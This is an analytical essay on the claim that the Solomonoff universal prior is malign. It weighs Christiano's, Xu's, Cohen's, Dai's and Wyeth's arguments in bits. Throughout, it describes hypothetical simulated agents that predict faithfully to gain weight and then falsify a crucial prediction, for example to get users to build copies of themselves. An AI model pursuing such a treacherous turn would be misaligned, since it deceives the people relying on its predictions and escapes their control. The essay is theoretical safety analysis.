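# Malign hypotheses in the universal prior and the risk to program induction

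## Solomonoff induction and the claim that its prior is malign

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, discards programs that contradict the data, and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. No computer can carry this out exactly, but theorists study it as a model of what an ideal learner would do if it began with no knowledge of the world.

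The starting weights make up the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this prior may be flawed because some short programs compute entire universes. Intelligent beings may arise in some of those universes and may have reasons to shape what their program outputs. They could match real data for as long as that suited them, then supply a false prediction when somebody relied on it. Researchers call this "malign".

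### Programs as hypotheses

Take the data to be a string of bits, perhaps from a camera. A hypothesis is then a program that prints such a string on some fixed *universal machine*, meaning a computer or programming language that can run every program there is. A program of k bits gets weight 2^(−k). So a 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. The universal prior probability of a string x is the sum of these weights over all the programs whose output begins with x:

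M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is "minimal" if removing any bits from its end would stop it from printing x. Without that condition, the sum would count the same program many times, each with different padding.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives Solomonoff's preference for short programs from indifference among programs of equal length. If every program of some great length ℓ gets the same weight, 2^(−ℓ), then a program that needs only k bits appears 2^(ℓ−k) times, once for each way of filling the remaining ℓ−k bits, and its copies together weigh 2^(−k). The same weighting arises if the machine is fed coin flips in place of a program. M(x) is then the probability that it prints x, and short programs contribute more because coin flips are more likely to produce them.

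The programs in the examples so far print definite bits, but Solomonoff induction can also use programs that output probabilities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) defines it this way. The hypotheses are all the computable probability distributions over strings, each with prior weight 2^(−length of its program). (Strictly, they are "semi-distributions", whose probabilities can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing.) The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

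### Prediction by conditioning

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by keeping only the programs that fit the data so far and comparing the total weight of those that output each possible symbol next. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) illustrates this by predicting the next bit after 0101, scaling the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011 so that they add up to one.

Suppose for simplicity that only two programs fit 0101. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 repeatedly, so it predicts 0. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 and then only ones, so it predicts 1. (These lengths are made up. Real ones would depend on the machine.) The weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the method gives a probability of 8/9 that the next bit is 0.

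If a 0 arrives, the 13-bit program is ruled out. But if the two programs had agreed for another million bits before diverging, the odds would still have been 8 to 1 at that point, because data that both programs predict equally well doesn't change their relative weights. The number of programs also matters. Eight different 13-bit programs that all predict 1 would together weigh as much as the 10-bit program, making the prediction an even bet.

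A program that outputs probabilities loses weight more gradually, because each step multiplies its weight by the probability it gave to the bit that came. A short program that predicts badly soon loses its initial advantage. For example, a 3-bit program that gives every bit a probability of one half starts with 128 times the weight of the 10-bit program. After seven bits of alternating data their weights are equal, and after twenty the 3-bit program has 1/8,192 of the other's weight.

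### The guarantee on total loss

The usual penalty for a prediction in this field is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. In base 2, loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/1,024 gives 10 bits, and 1 gives zero. Adding the losses along a string corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so a predictor's total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole string x.

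Now take any program in the mixture. Let k be its length and q(x) the probability it gives to the string x. Then:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) · q(x), because this program's share is one of the terms in the sum M(x)

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + k, taking logarithms of both sides

The total log loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of any program in the mixture by at most the program's length in bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a bound of this kind for mixtures in general, where the excess is at most minus the logarithm of the predictor's starting weight. The bound holds on every finite string, even if none of the programs is the true source of the data.

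If some 1,000-bit program predicts a camera's stream perfectly, Solomonoff induction loses at most 1,000 bits on that stream, however long the camera runs. Rathmanner and Hutter give a related bound for any sequence that a program can generate exactly. The probabilities placed on wrong bits, summed over the entire infinite future, are at most the length of the shortest such program times ln 2 (about 0.69). For a 1,000-bit program, that total is about 693, so the predictions must eventually become nearly perfect. The bound limits the total loss but not where in the stream it falls, and malign hypotheses would exploit that.

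### The choice of universal machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Xu invents a deliberately clumsy language, python^10, which ignores any character outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Most programs are about ten times as long in python^10 as in ordinary Python. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code, so a programmer in python^10 can write that one command with each character repeated ten times and then write everything else normally inside the quotes.

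Any universal machine can run programs written for another by using an interpreter. If an interpreter for the first machine is 300 bits long on the second, then no program needs to be more than 300 bits longer on the second than on the first. This is the invariance theorem, and it is why people often say that the choice of machine matters only "up to a constant".

The constant can be enormous, though. A difference of 300 bits in length changes the weight by a factor of about 10^90. Sterkenburg notes that two fixed machines' measures of a string's complexity per bit converge as the string grows. If the machines are chosen after the string is fixed, however, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything. Even with the machines fixed, their predictions need not converge on every sequence. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity is what makes the theory work. The proof of the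 guarantee relies on every hypothesis having some positive weight, and a prior can meet that condition without any natural interpretation in terms of short descriptions.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how a universal prior can misdirect AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and picks actions to maximise reward. For any computable rule of behaviour, the paper constructs a prior that puts half its weight on an environment that behaves just like the ordinary universal mixture until the agent breaks the rule, then gives zero reward forever. An agent with this prior follows the rule unless its prospects under the rule are already very poor. Because it follows the rule, it never sees evidence against the hypothesis that breaking it ends all reward.

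That result requires someone to rig the machine. A similar hypothesis is central to Christiano's argument, and it predicts accurately until a critical moment, but he claims that such hypotheses have a lot of weight even on machines that nobody has rigged.

### Why no computer can run it

The sum M(x) runs over infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print anything. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding the term for each one that produces x. But a prediction is a ratio of two such sums, and Sterkenburg points out that approximations to the ratio eventually converge but can get worse along the way.

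A short argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and then writing down a bit to which it gave at most one half. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step, so its total loss grows without bound. But a program can generate the sequence by following this recipe, so Solomonoff induction loses only a bounded amount on it. Any predictor that runs on a computer is therefore at best an approximation, and limits on computing time may change the case for malignity a good deal.

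### Description length and two-part codes

Many practical methods keep Solomonoff induction's preference for short hypotheses but do not consider every program. A *description-length prior* is any prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions in a fixed language, which may be much smaller than a universal machine's.

These methods usually score a hypothesis with a *two-part code*, which counts the bits needed to write down the hypothesis and the data it leaves unexplained. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the minimum message length principle in these terms, and the better-known minimum description length principle grew out of the same idea. Under the universal prior, a program's weight after some data is 2^(−length) times the probability it gave to those data. The negative base-2 logarithm of this weight is the program's length plus its log loss, so a hypothesis whose total is n bits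 lower than another's is favoured by odds of 2^n to 1.

Suppose the data are 1,000 bits long. A 40-bit program reproduces them exactly, for a total of 40 bits. A 12-bit program gets two positions wrong. Naming one position out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so its total is about 32 (ignoring the few bits for stating how many corrections follow). The flawed program is therefore favored by about 8 bits, or 256 to 1. One more error would bring its total to about 42, and the exact program would be favored instead. People on both sides of the malignity debate also state their estimates this way, measuring both program length and errors in bits.

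### The argument in five steps

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a hypothetical use of the universal prior. People want an answer from somebody who will spend a year thinking in a sealed room. They condition the prior on earlier data and use it to predict what that person will write. If the prediction is good, they get the result of a year's thought immediately, and they will presumably act on it.

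Xu lists four kinds of program that could predict what a human will type next, a task similar to predicting such a stream. The first simulates the human and their immediate surroundings, the second simulates the whole Earth, and the third runs the universe from its beginning and outputs what that human types. The fourth runs a completely different universe, in which somebody has a reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the human types in that simulation.

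A program that runs the real universe from its beginning may well be shorter than one that simulates a single room, because the beginning of the universe may be simpler to describe than a room full of furniture and a person. The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time. But the laws of physics alone do not predict what a camera or a keyboard will record. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that the hypothesis must also contain the observer's location in time and space. The program that describes our world and reads off the stream we want is the *intended hypothesis*, and finding the right location may take up much of its length. This is why the fourth kind of program could compete with it. The shortest program of that kind may go through another universe, much as the shortest program in python^10 goes through exec,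 and it would inherit any problems with that route.

Christiano's argument then goes like this.

1. Some short programs compute universes in which goal-directed beings arise. The program's text holds only simple laws and a starting state, and the beings appear if it runs for long enough. The literature calls them "consequentialists"; *simulated agents* is a plainer name.
2. These agents can reach an *output channel*. Every such program needs a rule that turns part of its universe into output bits, for example "read this cell at regular intervals". The agents work out which rules are simple to state, and take control of the places that those rules would read.
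3. They choose which data to match. No one can match every string, so they look for predictors in other universes who use the universal prior for important decisions, and write out the data streams those predictors are watching.
4. They predict well and gain weight. As the real data come in, the programs that fit badly fall away, and the agents' program takes a larger share of what is left.
5. They falsify a prediction that matters. At some decisive moment the agents write a continuation that serves their own ends. The users of the prior take it seriously and act on it, and the agents have influenced a universe they could never visit.

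For the last step, Xu imagines a user who asks which computer program to write and run next. Agents who controlled the answer could get the user to build something that shares their values, or even a copy of themselves.

The agents' program only has to be short compared with the intended hypothesis, not in any absolute sense. By the earlier arithmetic, if the two have agreed so far and the agents' program is 3 bits longer, the agents hold one ninth of the combined weight. If it is 20 bits longer, they hold about a millionth, too little to affect most decisions. If it is 20 bits shorter, they hold nearly all of it. Doubts about individual steps in the argument can also be converted into bits. A step that works out in the agents' favor one time in a thousand is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to their program. Xu compares the argument to an existence claim, since a single sufficiently simple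 universe with the right inhabitants would be enough. That makes it hard to refute by showing that most simulated agents would be uninterested or incompetent. But the agents' weight still depends on the program lengths, and the existence claim doesn't make any particular estimate of those lengths correct.

### Malign and merely inaccurate

A *malign hypothesis* is a program containing simulated agents who control its predictions and predict well until a false prediction serves their goals. The prior is malign for a given use if such hypotheses keep enough weight to sway the decision.

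The 3-bit program that gives every bit a probability of one half is inaccurate but not malign. It is penalized at every step, and its errors have nothing to do with how anyone plans to use the predictions. A malign hypothesis can predict perfectly until an error would most benefit the agents it simulates, so a long run of good predictions is poor evidence that the next important one is safe. Some simulated agents might never lie, and their programs would just be roundabout ways of predicting correctly.

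One objection is that a program that predicts the first million bits correctly and then switches to false predictions ought to be longer than the same program without the switch, so honest predictors would always outweigh their malign versions. This is true of the 13-bit program in the example above, which needed its extra bits to specify the change from alternation to ones. Xu replies that the malign hypotheses in Christiano's argument contain no such instruction. The program specifies a universe and a way of reading it. The inhabitants themselves devise the plan to predict well and then deceive, because it helps them get what they want, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. This reply seems sound, but the program still needs bits to specify a universe whose inhabitants would form that plan and be able to carry it out.

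### The debate since 2016

Christiano set out the argument in a blog post titled *What does the universal prior actually look like?* In June 2017 *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* treated the conclusion as established and looked for repairs. Most of the wider discussion took place on the online forum LessWrong, whose index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists the main contributions. X4vier posted a set of objections in June 2018, and another post the following month tried to clarify what the argument claimed. Xu's exposition came out in October 2020 and became the version that many later writers answer. In August 2022 Charlie Steiner agreed that the prior is malign but said in the post's title that it is not a big deal. In August 2024 nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, wrote that the argument had never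 made sense and that its critics seemed to have overlooked the reason. That November David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, held that Solomonoff induction contributes little to the argument and that a more general one can replace it. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved part of the way from scepticism to acceptance, while still guessing that the prior is probably not malign in practice. By Wyeth's account the problem more or less comes down to comparing the length of the laws of physics of the simulators' universe with the length of a pointer to our planet and predictor within our own. New forum posts were linking to Wyeth's in November 2025, and Abram Demski, who had also taken part in the discussion, edited the index page in February 2026.

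## Why short programs could contain goal-directed agents

Christiano's argument requires short programs that compute whole universes. A program's length depends on how much has to be written down, not on how much happens when it runs, so a program that computes a universe can be shorter than one that computes a single room.

### A universe in fewer bits than a room

To simulate a room from this morning onward, a program has to start with the room as it was this morning. It could leave out most of the roughly 10^27 air molecules, but not the furniture, the camera's wiring or the memories of the person at the keyboard. These all came from a long history, and a program that doesn't simulate that history has to specify them directly.

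A program that simulates the universe from its beginning needs only the laws of physics and the initial state. The laws we know are compact. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, notes that the standard model of particle physics, which covers all known phenomena except gravity, has about 20 unexplained parameters. At 50 bits each, they would take up 1,000 bits. Nobody knows the total once the equations, gravity and the initial state are included, but describing a furnished room with a person in it would probably take far more bits.

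Because the universal prior doesn't penalize running time, a program can get shorter by repeating a step more often if the larger number is easier to write, as Xu points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. For example, "repeat 10^100 times" is shorter than "repeat 48,213,907,226,154 times". A program that simulates billions of years of physics from a simple starting state can therefore be shorter than one that simulates a minute of physics from a detailed snapshot. A prior that penalizes running time would weaken this advantage.

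A part can take more bits to describe than the whole it belongs to. One commenter on Xu's post argued that the simplest way to specify the Earth is to specify the universe's initial state, its laws and the Earth's location. The commenter was answering a reader who objected that the early universe can't be simpler than the Earth, because quantum mechanics conserves information. Hutter gives an extreme example, the string formed by writing the binary numbers in order: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A tiny program prints it, and it contains every finite string of bits, including the complete recording of any camera.

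Simple laws can produce complicated results, too. The usual example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It has an endless grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Hobbyists have built working computers out of patterns on this grid. Xu thinks it likely that goal-directed beings would appear somewhere in such a universe, because evolution is a fairly simple regularity that should turn up in many places. They would tend to spread, controlling more of their universe the longer the program ran. Our own universe is the only known case of simple laws leading to such beings, so we know it can happen, but not how short a program would be enough.

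### The cost of finding our data

Hutter's counting string contains everything, but you can't predict anything with it unless you know where in the string your recording begins, and writing down that position takes about as many bits as the recording itself. The observer's location therefore has to count towards a theory's total length. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives Hutter's rule as choosing the theory that minimizes length(theory) + length(observer's location).

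The length of the intended hypothesis includes the bits needed to specify our physics, our universe's starting conditions and a pointer to our data stream. The visible universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic meters and an age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds, so naming one cubic meter takes about 268 bits and naming one second about 59. If the pointer is a plain address in space and time, it therefore takes roughly 327 bits, or 41 bytes. The address gets longer if the universe extends far beyond what we can see. The program also needs a rule for turning the state of a camera's circuits into bits, whose length is much harder to estimate. If the laws involve chance, the program must also specify the chance outcomes or accept log loss for failing to predict them.

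### Two sums of lengths

The rival program computes a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory on LessWrong, set out the two lengths in a comment that Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Dai and Wyeth call our world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria. Write K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a from b. Then, in Dai's version:

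Intended hypothesis: K(physics) + K(Predictoria's start | physics) + K(pointer to our planet | the rest)

Rival: K(physics) + K(Adversaria's start | physics) + K(pointer to a simulation of our planet | the rest)

Dai assumes for simplicity that the two universes obey the same deterministic laws and differ only in how they start, so the terms for the laws cancel. Adversaria's inhabitants have colonized their universe and run a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each a full physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The program's text doesn't describe any of this technology, because it develops from the starting conditions. Dai therefore expects each reconstruction to have about as much weight as the real Predictoria, and all of them together to far outweigh it.

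A trillion is about 2^40, so the reconstructions would have a combined advantage of 40 bits if the pointer to each one were as short as the pointer to the real planet. But naming one item among a trillion takes 40 bits, and if those bits are added to an equally long address, the advantage is gone. The number of copies matters less than the share of Adversaria's easily named places that hold one. If that share is one in 10^20, while the planet we want occupies one place in 10^30 of Predictoria, the simulations are ahead by a factor of 10^10, or about 33 bits. A civilization that fills its universe with simulations could plausibly get such a lead. Dai also needs civilizations like ours to become simulators fairly often, and hopes that the number of simulations makes up for the civilizations that never run any.

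Wyeth considers the more general case, in which Adversaria has laws of its own. Its physics then adds to the length of the rival program, which can win only by saving at least as many bits on the pointer. Wyeth came to think that it could save some, because simulators would only care about places where somebody makes decisions. They wouldn't try to predict what a sensor would record inside a star or a dust cloud, whereas the intended hypothesis needs bits to rule out those places. This saving is part of what the literature calls the anthropic update. Wyeth had at first thought the program could save nothing on the pointer, since the simulators have to pick out our planet too.

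Two of Wyeth's conditions concern the program's length. First, the simulators have to evolve, because if the program's text contained a definition of intelligence, a shorter program could use that definition to point straight at the predictor in our world. Second, they probably have to evolve fairly early, because specifying a very late moment in Adversaria's history may take many bits. Wyeth credits Abram Demski with this point.

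### When a detour makes a program shorter

Xu's python^10, a version of Python in which each letter outside quotation marks is written ten times, is a small example of the same trade-off. A program that prints "Hello, world!" by calling print directly is 67 characters long. If the program uses exec instead, the word "exec" takes 40 letters, but "print" goes inside the quotes and takes only its usual five, for a total of 66 characters. That saves one character here, and nearly 9,000 for a program with 1,000 letters of code.

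Calling exec adds a fixed length to a program, but almost any program long enough to be interesting saves more than that by using it. In Xu's analogy, exec corresponds to the simulators' universe. Specifying that universe's laws and starting conditions adds the fixed length, and the saving has to come from a shorter way of picking out our data. Xu adds that if python^10 had a security feature that ordinary Python lacked, it would do little good, since nearly all the shortest programs would run as ordinary Python anyway.

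The analogy makes it plausible that the shortest program for a task could use a strange method, but it doesn't establish that this particular method is shorter. We can count the characters in the two versions of "Hello, world!", but for the simulators we have only estimates of the length they add and even rougher estimates of the length they save.

### Xu's estimate of the price

Xu uses the Game of Life as a stand-in for the simulators' universe and prices it in bytes (a byte is 8 bits).

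A program that simulates a universe must first specify its rules. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the lowest figure, arguing that simulators could concentrate on predictors whose universal machine happens to give the simulators' own universe a short description. A friend of Xu's thinks the 6-byte version contains only about 4 bytes of information.

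A rule of this kind has to say, for each possible number of live neighbors from 0 to 8, whether a dead cell comes to life and whether a live one survives. That is 18 yes-or-no choices, or 18 bits, so 6 bytes isn't absurdly low for the rule itself. But the program also needs a grid, a way of counting neighbors and a loop, and very short versions get these from the language. APL Wiki gives a 17-character solution in APL, a symbol-heavy programming language, that relies on a built-in operator for working through a cell's neighborhood. On a machine without such an operator, the program would also have to include the code for it.

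Choosing a more neutral machine would help if we knew which one that was. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* calls this a big open question with no answer in sight. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) proves that for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them some probability is a simplicity prior under some code, to within a factor of two. Such a code could give a hypothesis with probability p a codeword of −log₂ p bits, rounded up, which adds less than one bit. "Six bytes" therefore means little until somebody fixes the language. Xu's reason for taking the minimum is fair, but taking it limits the simulators to influencing people who use a machine that suits the simulators.

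The starting pattern is the weakest item. Xu guesses that an 8-by-8 block of cells, which would take 64 bits, or 8 bytes, to specify, could hold a pattern that eventually gives rise to intelligent life. The evidence offered is that the smallest pattern known to grow forever has 10 cells, and that HighLife, a close relative of the Game of Life, has a self-replicating pattern of 12 cells. Both facts are weak evidence for intelligence, because a pattern can grow forever by repeatedly leaving the same debris behind, and evolution needs copies with variations that can be inherited. Nobody has shown that any pattern this small, on an otherwise empty grid, leads to evolution. The computers that hobbyists have built in the Game of Life are large and carefully designed.

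A bigger pattern would take more bits, though perhaps not prohibitively many. A 30-by-30 block takes 900 bits, and an 89-by-89 block takes 7,921. The program could also fill the grid with something like Hutter's counting string, which contains every finite pattern somewhere and takes very few bits to generate. But a particular pattern of 1,000 cells would then typically first appear something like 2^1,000 cells along, and its descendants would have to survive among a lot of unrelated activity. Unless they spread very widely, the bits saved on the starting pattern would be needed for the pointer instead.

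The sampling rule comes last, and it reads a given cell at a fixed interval of ticks. Xu allows 2 bytes for it, assuming that the cell takes almost no information to specify and that the interval is whatever large number is easiest to write. Two bytes can encode only 65,536 different rules, and whether the simulators could control a cell that one of these rules reads is a separate question.

The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The prior weights at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 2^7,920, which is more than 10^2,000. The range is a guess, and neither end is based on a calculation.

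Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who doubts that the prior is malign, guessed in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that the emergence of agents would take 18 bits. He expected that an hour's thought would probably leave the figure between 10 and 50. His figure excludes an unstated allowance for what even the simplest programs need, so it isn't strictly comparable with Xu's 112 bits for the rules and the starting pattern. Still, Cohen's figure is lower than Xu's even though he is the skeptic, because his doubts are mostly about what the agents would have to do next.

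### The megabyte on the other side

Xu compares these 16 bytes with the information in the data. Anyone who uses the universal prior for an important decision will already have observed that they are using it, that the decision is important, and which universal machine they have chosen. Few programs produce observers in that position. Xu puts the information at a megabyte or more, while admitting to some "cart-horse issues" with the reasoning. If every program that fits the data is at least a million bytes long, specifying a universe of agents takes up a tiny part of that length, leaving nearly all of it for making the agents interested in this particular decision.

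A reader objected in the comments that the agents compete with the true explanation of the data, which is much shorter, rather than with the raw data. Xu replied that the megabyte referred to the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Xu also doubted that it makes sense to think of the agents as competing with the true explanation, and compared the 16 bytes to the length of the exec function.

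I think the objection survives this reply, because the intended hypothesis is one of the programs that produce the data.

If all such programs are at least a megabyte long, then so is the intended one, and the shared megabyte doesn't affect their relative weights. Those depend on the difference between the programs' lengths, not the ratio. An extra 128 bits divides a program's weight by about 3 × 10^38, whether the rest of the program is a hundred bytes long or a million. A program containing agents therefore has to make up for any extra bits it needs in order to outweigh the intended one.

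The megabyte estimate is also doubtful. In a deterministic universe with simple laws and a simple initial state, the shortest program for a camera's recording is no longer than one that specifies the laws, the initial state and a pointer to the recording. That might take a few hundred or a few thousand bytes, however long the recording is. The shortest program would reach a megabyte only if the pointer were very complicated or chance events supplied most of the information. If chance events supplied it, the agents' program would also have to contain their outcomes to match the recording.

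Another commenter objected that there are few small worlds to do the manipulating and very many complicated ones to manipulate. There are fewer than 2^129 programs of 128 bits or less, and each prints only one string. If our data take a megabyte to specify, no 16-byte program can print them. The agents' program needs further bits to select our stream from all the others they might match. Which hypothesis gets more weight depends mainly on how the number of those bits compares with the length of the pointer in the intended hypothesis.

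Suppose, generously, that the agents could save all 327 bits of the earlier address. If their universe took 128 bits to specify, which is Xu's central estimate, they would be about 200 bits ahead, but at 1,000 bytes they would be more than 7,600 bits behind. A complicated rule for reading the camera would help them if they could avoid specifying it, and every bit they needed to select our stream would count against them. Xu's range includes both a prior that the agents dominate and one in which they hardly matter.

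### Whether a malign program must be longer than an honest one

One objection, which Xu calls "malign implies complex," is that a program that turns malign must always be longer than an honest one. If that were right, these estimates would be unnecessary.

Some programs that predict correctly at first and then turn are longer than the intended hypothesis, and so have less weight. One example is the intended hypothesis with an added instruction to flip every bit after a certain point. If that point is an arbitrary position around the millionth bit, specifying it takes about 20 bits. If the instruction to flip takes another 10, the altered program has about a billionth of the original's weight. Deleting the addition leaves a shorter program that never turns.

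The agents' program contains no such addition to delete, because the agents themselves decide to turn. Making this program honest would require lengthening it with a rule that overrides the agents, or choosing a different universe. The relevant honest program is the intended hypothesis, and its length doesn't depend on the agents' plans, so we still have to compare the lengths of the two programs.

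However, many civilizations would never think of influencing the prior, or wouldn't find it worth the trouble, so a program needs some extra bits to pick out a universe with a civilization that tries. Those bits could, for instance, vary the universe's starting pattern.

In the exchange with Christiano, Cohen allowed 15 bits for a civilization's decision to write out data streams that matter to other people's decisions, and 5 bits for its decision to betray those people. The total of 20 bits corresponds to about one civilization in a million. Christiano found this "surprisingly low" but not completely indefensible, and said it would depend on what a civilization would have to give up to gain the influence. He also saw little reason to count the two decisions separately, since a civilization that made the first would presumably already be planning the second. Cohen had separated them because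 some civilizations might believe that their existence depended on printing the right bits. On Cohen's figure, 31 out of 32 civilizations that tried to control their output would be trying to survive and would not want to deceive anyone.

A 20-bit penalty would be decisive if the two programs were otherwise equally long, but it would make almost no difference if the agents' program were 200 bits shorter, as in the generous case above.

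## Whether the agents could control what their program outputs

In the second step of Christiano's argument, the simulated agents take control of the part of their universe that the program turns into output bits. Michael Cohen objected to this step in 2021. Christiano replied in the comments, and the two exchanged estimates in bits.

### Life on the work tape

Cohen models the program as a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, with three kinds of tape. The machine reads random bits from an input tape, moving in one direction only. It uses one or more work tapes as memory, reading and writing on them in both directions. It can write on an output tape but can never read what it wrote there. At each step, a table of instructions determines which symbols to write, which tapes to move and which state comes next, based on the machine's current state and the symbols it is reading.

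Cohen's version of the universal prior gives more weight to machines with fewer states and equal weight to machines with the same number of states. Each machine, fed coin flips, produces a distribution of outputs, and the prior is the weighted mixture of these distributions.

The simulated universe is on the work tapes. Its physics consists of the instructions for those tapes, and nothing on the output tape affects it. The inhabitants could therefore discover every law of their physics without observing any output. Even if the output tape were an exact copy of a work tape, they would see no sign of the copying.

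### Cohen's objection

The instructions for the output tape are independent of the instructions for the work tapes. A machine with 10 states, two work tapes and an input tape, all using only 0 and 1, has 80 combinations of state and visible symbols (10 × 2 × 2 × 2). For each combination, the machine can write a 0 on the output tape, write a 1, or write nothing. The same universe can therefore have any of 3^80 output rules, all equally likely.

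Even if the inhabitants worked out that state 7 organizes most of what happens in their world, they would still have no reason to think that state 7 writes most of the output. Cohen objects that building a giant beacon relies on this kind of assumption, since a beacon stands out only by features that matter inside the world.

Singling out one of 3^80 rules takes about 127 bits. If the inhabitants have to pick one and act on it, they will be right about one time in 10^38. Effort and intelligence can improve those odds only if there is something to learn, and here there seems to be nothing. Cohen makes the more general point that if you know only the probabilities of the possible answers, guessing loses you on average at least as many bits as the entropy of those probabilities (the standard measure of uncertainty).

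These bits count against the agents because the same universe appears in many programs, each with its own output rule. The agents can't tell which program they are in, so they behave identically in all of them. Their actions produce the string they intended only in the programs whose rule matches their guess, so they gain only those programs' weight.

Cohen allows that the agents could get one clue from their continued existence. If they believe that somebody is running their universe to predict data and would stop it after the first wrong bit, then the fact that they still exist suggests that the output has been right so far. But in that case they should leave everything alone, and a deliberate false prediction would end their universe. They might also reason that a program with a lot of weight is probably among the shortest that print its string. A rule that read a simple part of their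 universe would tend to print a string that a much shorter program could also print. So they should expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their world, such as their own society, which are hard to rearrange to send a message.

Christiano did not accept this picture. He had in mind a user who reasons about what the universal prior would predict without running all its programs, so there may be no simulation for anyone to switch off. He was also thinking of agents who begin before their output channel has printed anything. A universe whose output had matched our data by luck before anyone tried to control it would be much rarer.

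### A camera needs a rule too

His main reply is that the intended hypothesis has the same problem. None of the 3^80 rules in the example reads the bits from a camera. A camera's data are scattered over a huge number of particles in a moving device, in a format that depends on how engineers designed it. A machine that printed those data would need many extra states to find and decode them.

Christiano therefore considers all the ways of adding states to a given physics so that it prints something. Nearly all of them print garbage. He supposes that a fraction 2^(−1000) of them read one particular camera on Earth, and that a fraction 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could bring about and control. The agents' channel then has 2^400 (about 10^120) times the weight of the camera. Both fractions are invented, and illustrate only that a channel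 can be very unlikely and still be far more likely than the camera.

The agents don't have to settle on one channel, either. They could arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, send signals out to infinity at unprecedented energies, and build a quadrillion cameras. If each of a quadrillion copies were as easy to pick out as the original, the copies together would gain 50 bits. (As with Dai's trillion simulations, the gain disappears if the larger number of places makes each address 50 bits longer. Christiano recognizes this, and says the agents need a larger share of their universe's interesting structures than the camera has of ours.)

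In the Game of Life, the agents could write their data into a single cell over consecutive ticks, where a rule like the 2-byte one in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* might read it. If creatures who knew nothing about cells built a hard drive, its data would be spread over a drifting pattern, which any rule for reading the data would have to describe. The agents could also move their data close to where the universe began, if that place is easier to specify than others. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera that Christiano couldn't beat with a simpler rule for reading something the agents control. He admitted that the camera has two advantages, which he called "tiny potatoes". It comes earlier in history, and its world contains fewer other interesting things that a rule could pick out.

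Cohen's symmetry between 0 and 1 matters very little. He pointed out that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0, which seems to leave the agents no way to make the next bit more likely to be a 1.

Suppose the data so far are 010 and the agents want the user to expect a 1. They encode the whole string 0101 in a beam of photons, using one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program whose output rule decodes the frequencies as they hoped prints 0101, while one that swaps them prints 1010 and is ruled out because its first bit contradicts the data. Swapping the frequencies therefore can't produce a program that matches 010 and then predicts a 0. The ambiguity halves the agents' weight, a loss of 1 bit. Rules for reading a camera have the same ambiguity.

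Cohen later conceded that he "wasn't quite right" to treat the agents as having no information at all. If the agents write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, that string becomes more likely to appear in the output, because it has a fairly short description given the world. He still thought they would have very little control, because simple alterations of their string would become almost as likely as the string itself.

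I think that refutes the impossibility argument, though not his doubts about the size of the effect. The agents need a correct guess somewhere in the mixture, and the remaining question is how much weight that guess has.

### An older version of the dispute

Much of this had already come up in June 2018, in the discussion under a post by X4vier that *Malign Prior Arguments* lists as "Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign". X4vier objected that the agents' output channels would be unnatural and take many bits to specify. Christiano gave the same answer then, that the intended channel is just as unnatural and only the difference between the two matters.

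X4vier agreed, but saw a gap in Christiano's argument. Specifying the channel takes up nearly all the length of the intended hypothesis, so the argument needs a reason to think that the agents' channel can be specified in much less. Christiano gave three reasons. The agents can look for whichever available channel is least awkward to specify. They can use what they know about which universal prior would make their own universe likely. And they can concentrate on important decisions without the program's text having to define importance.

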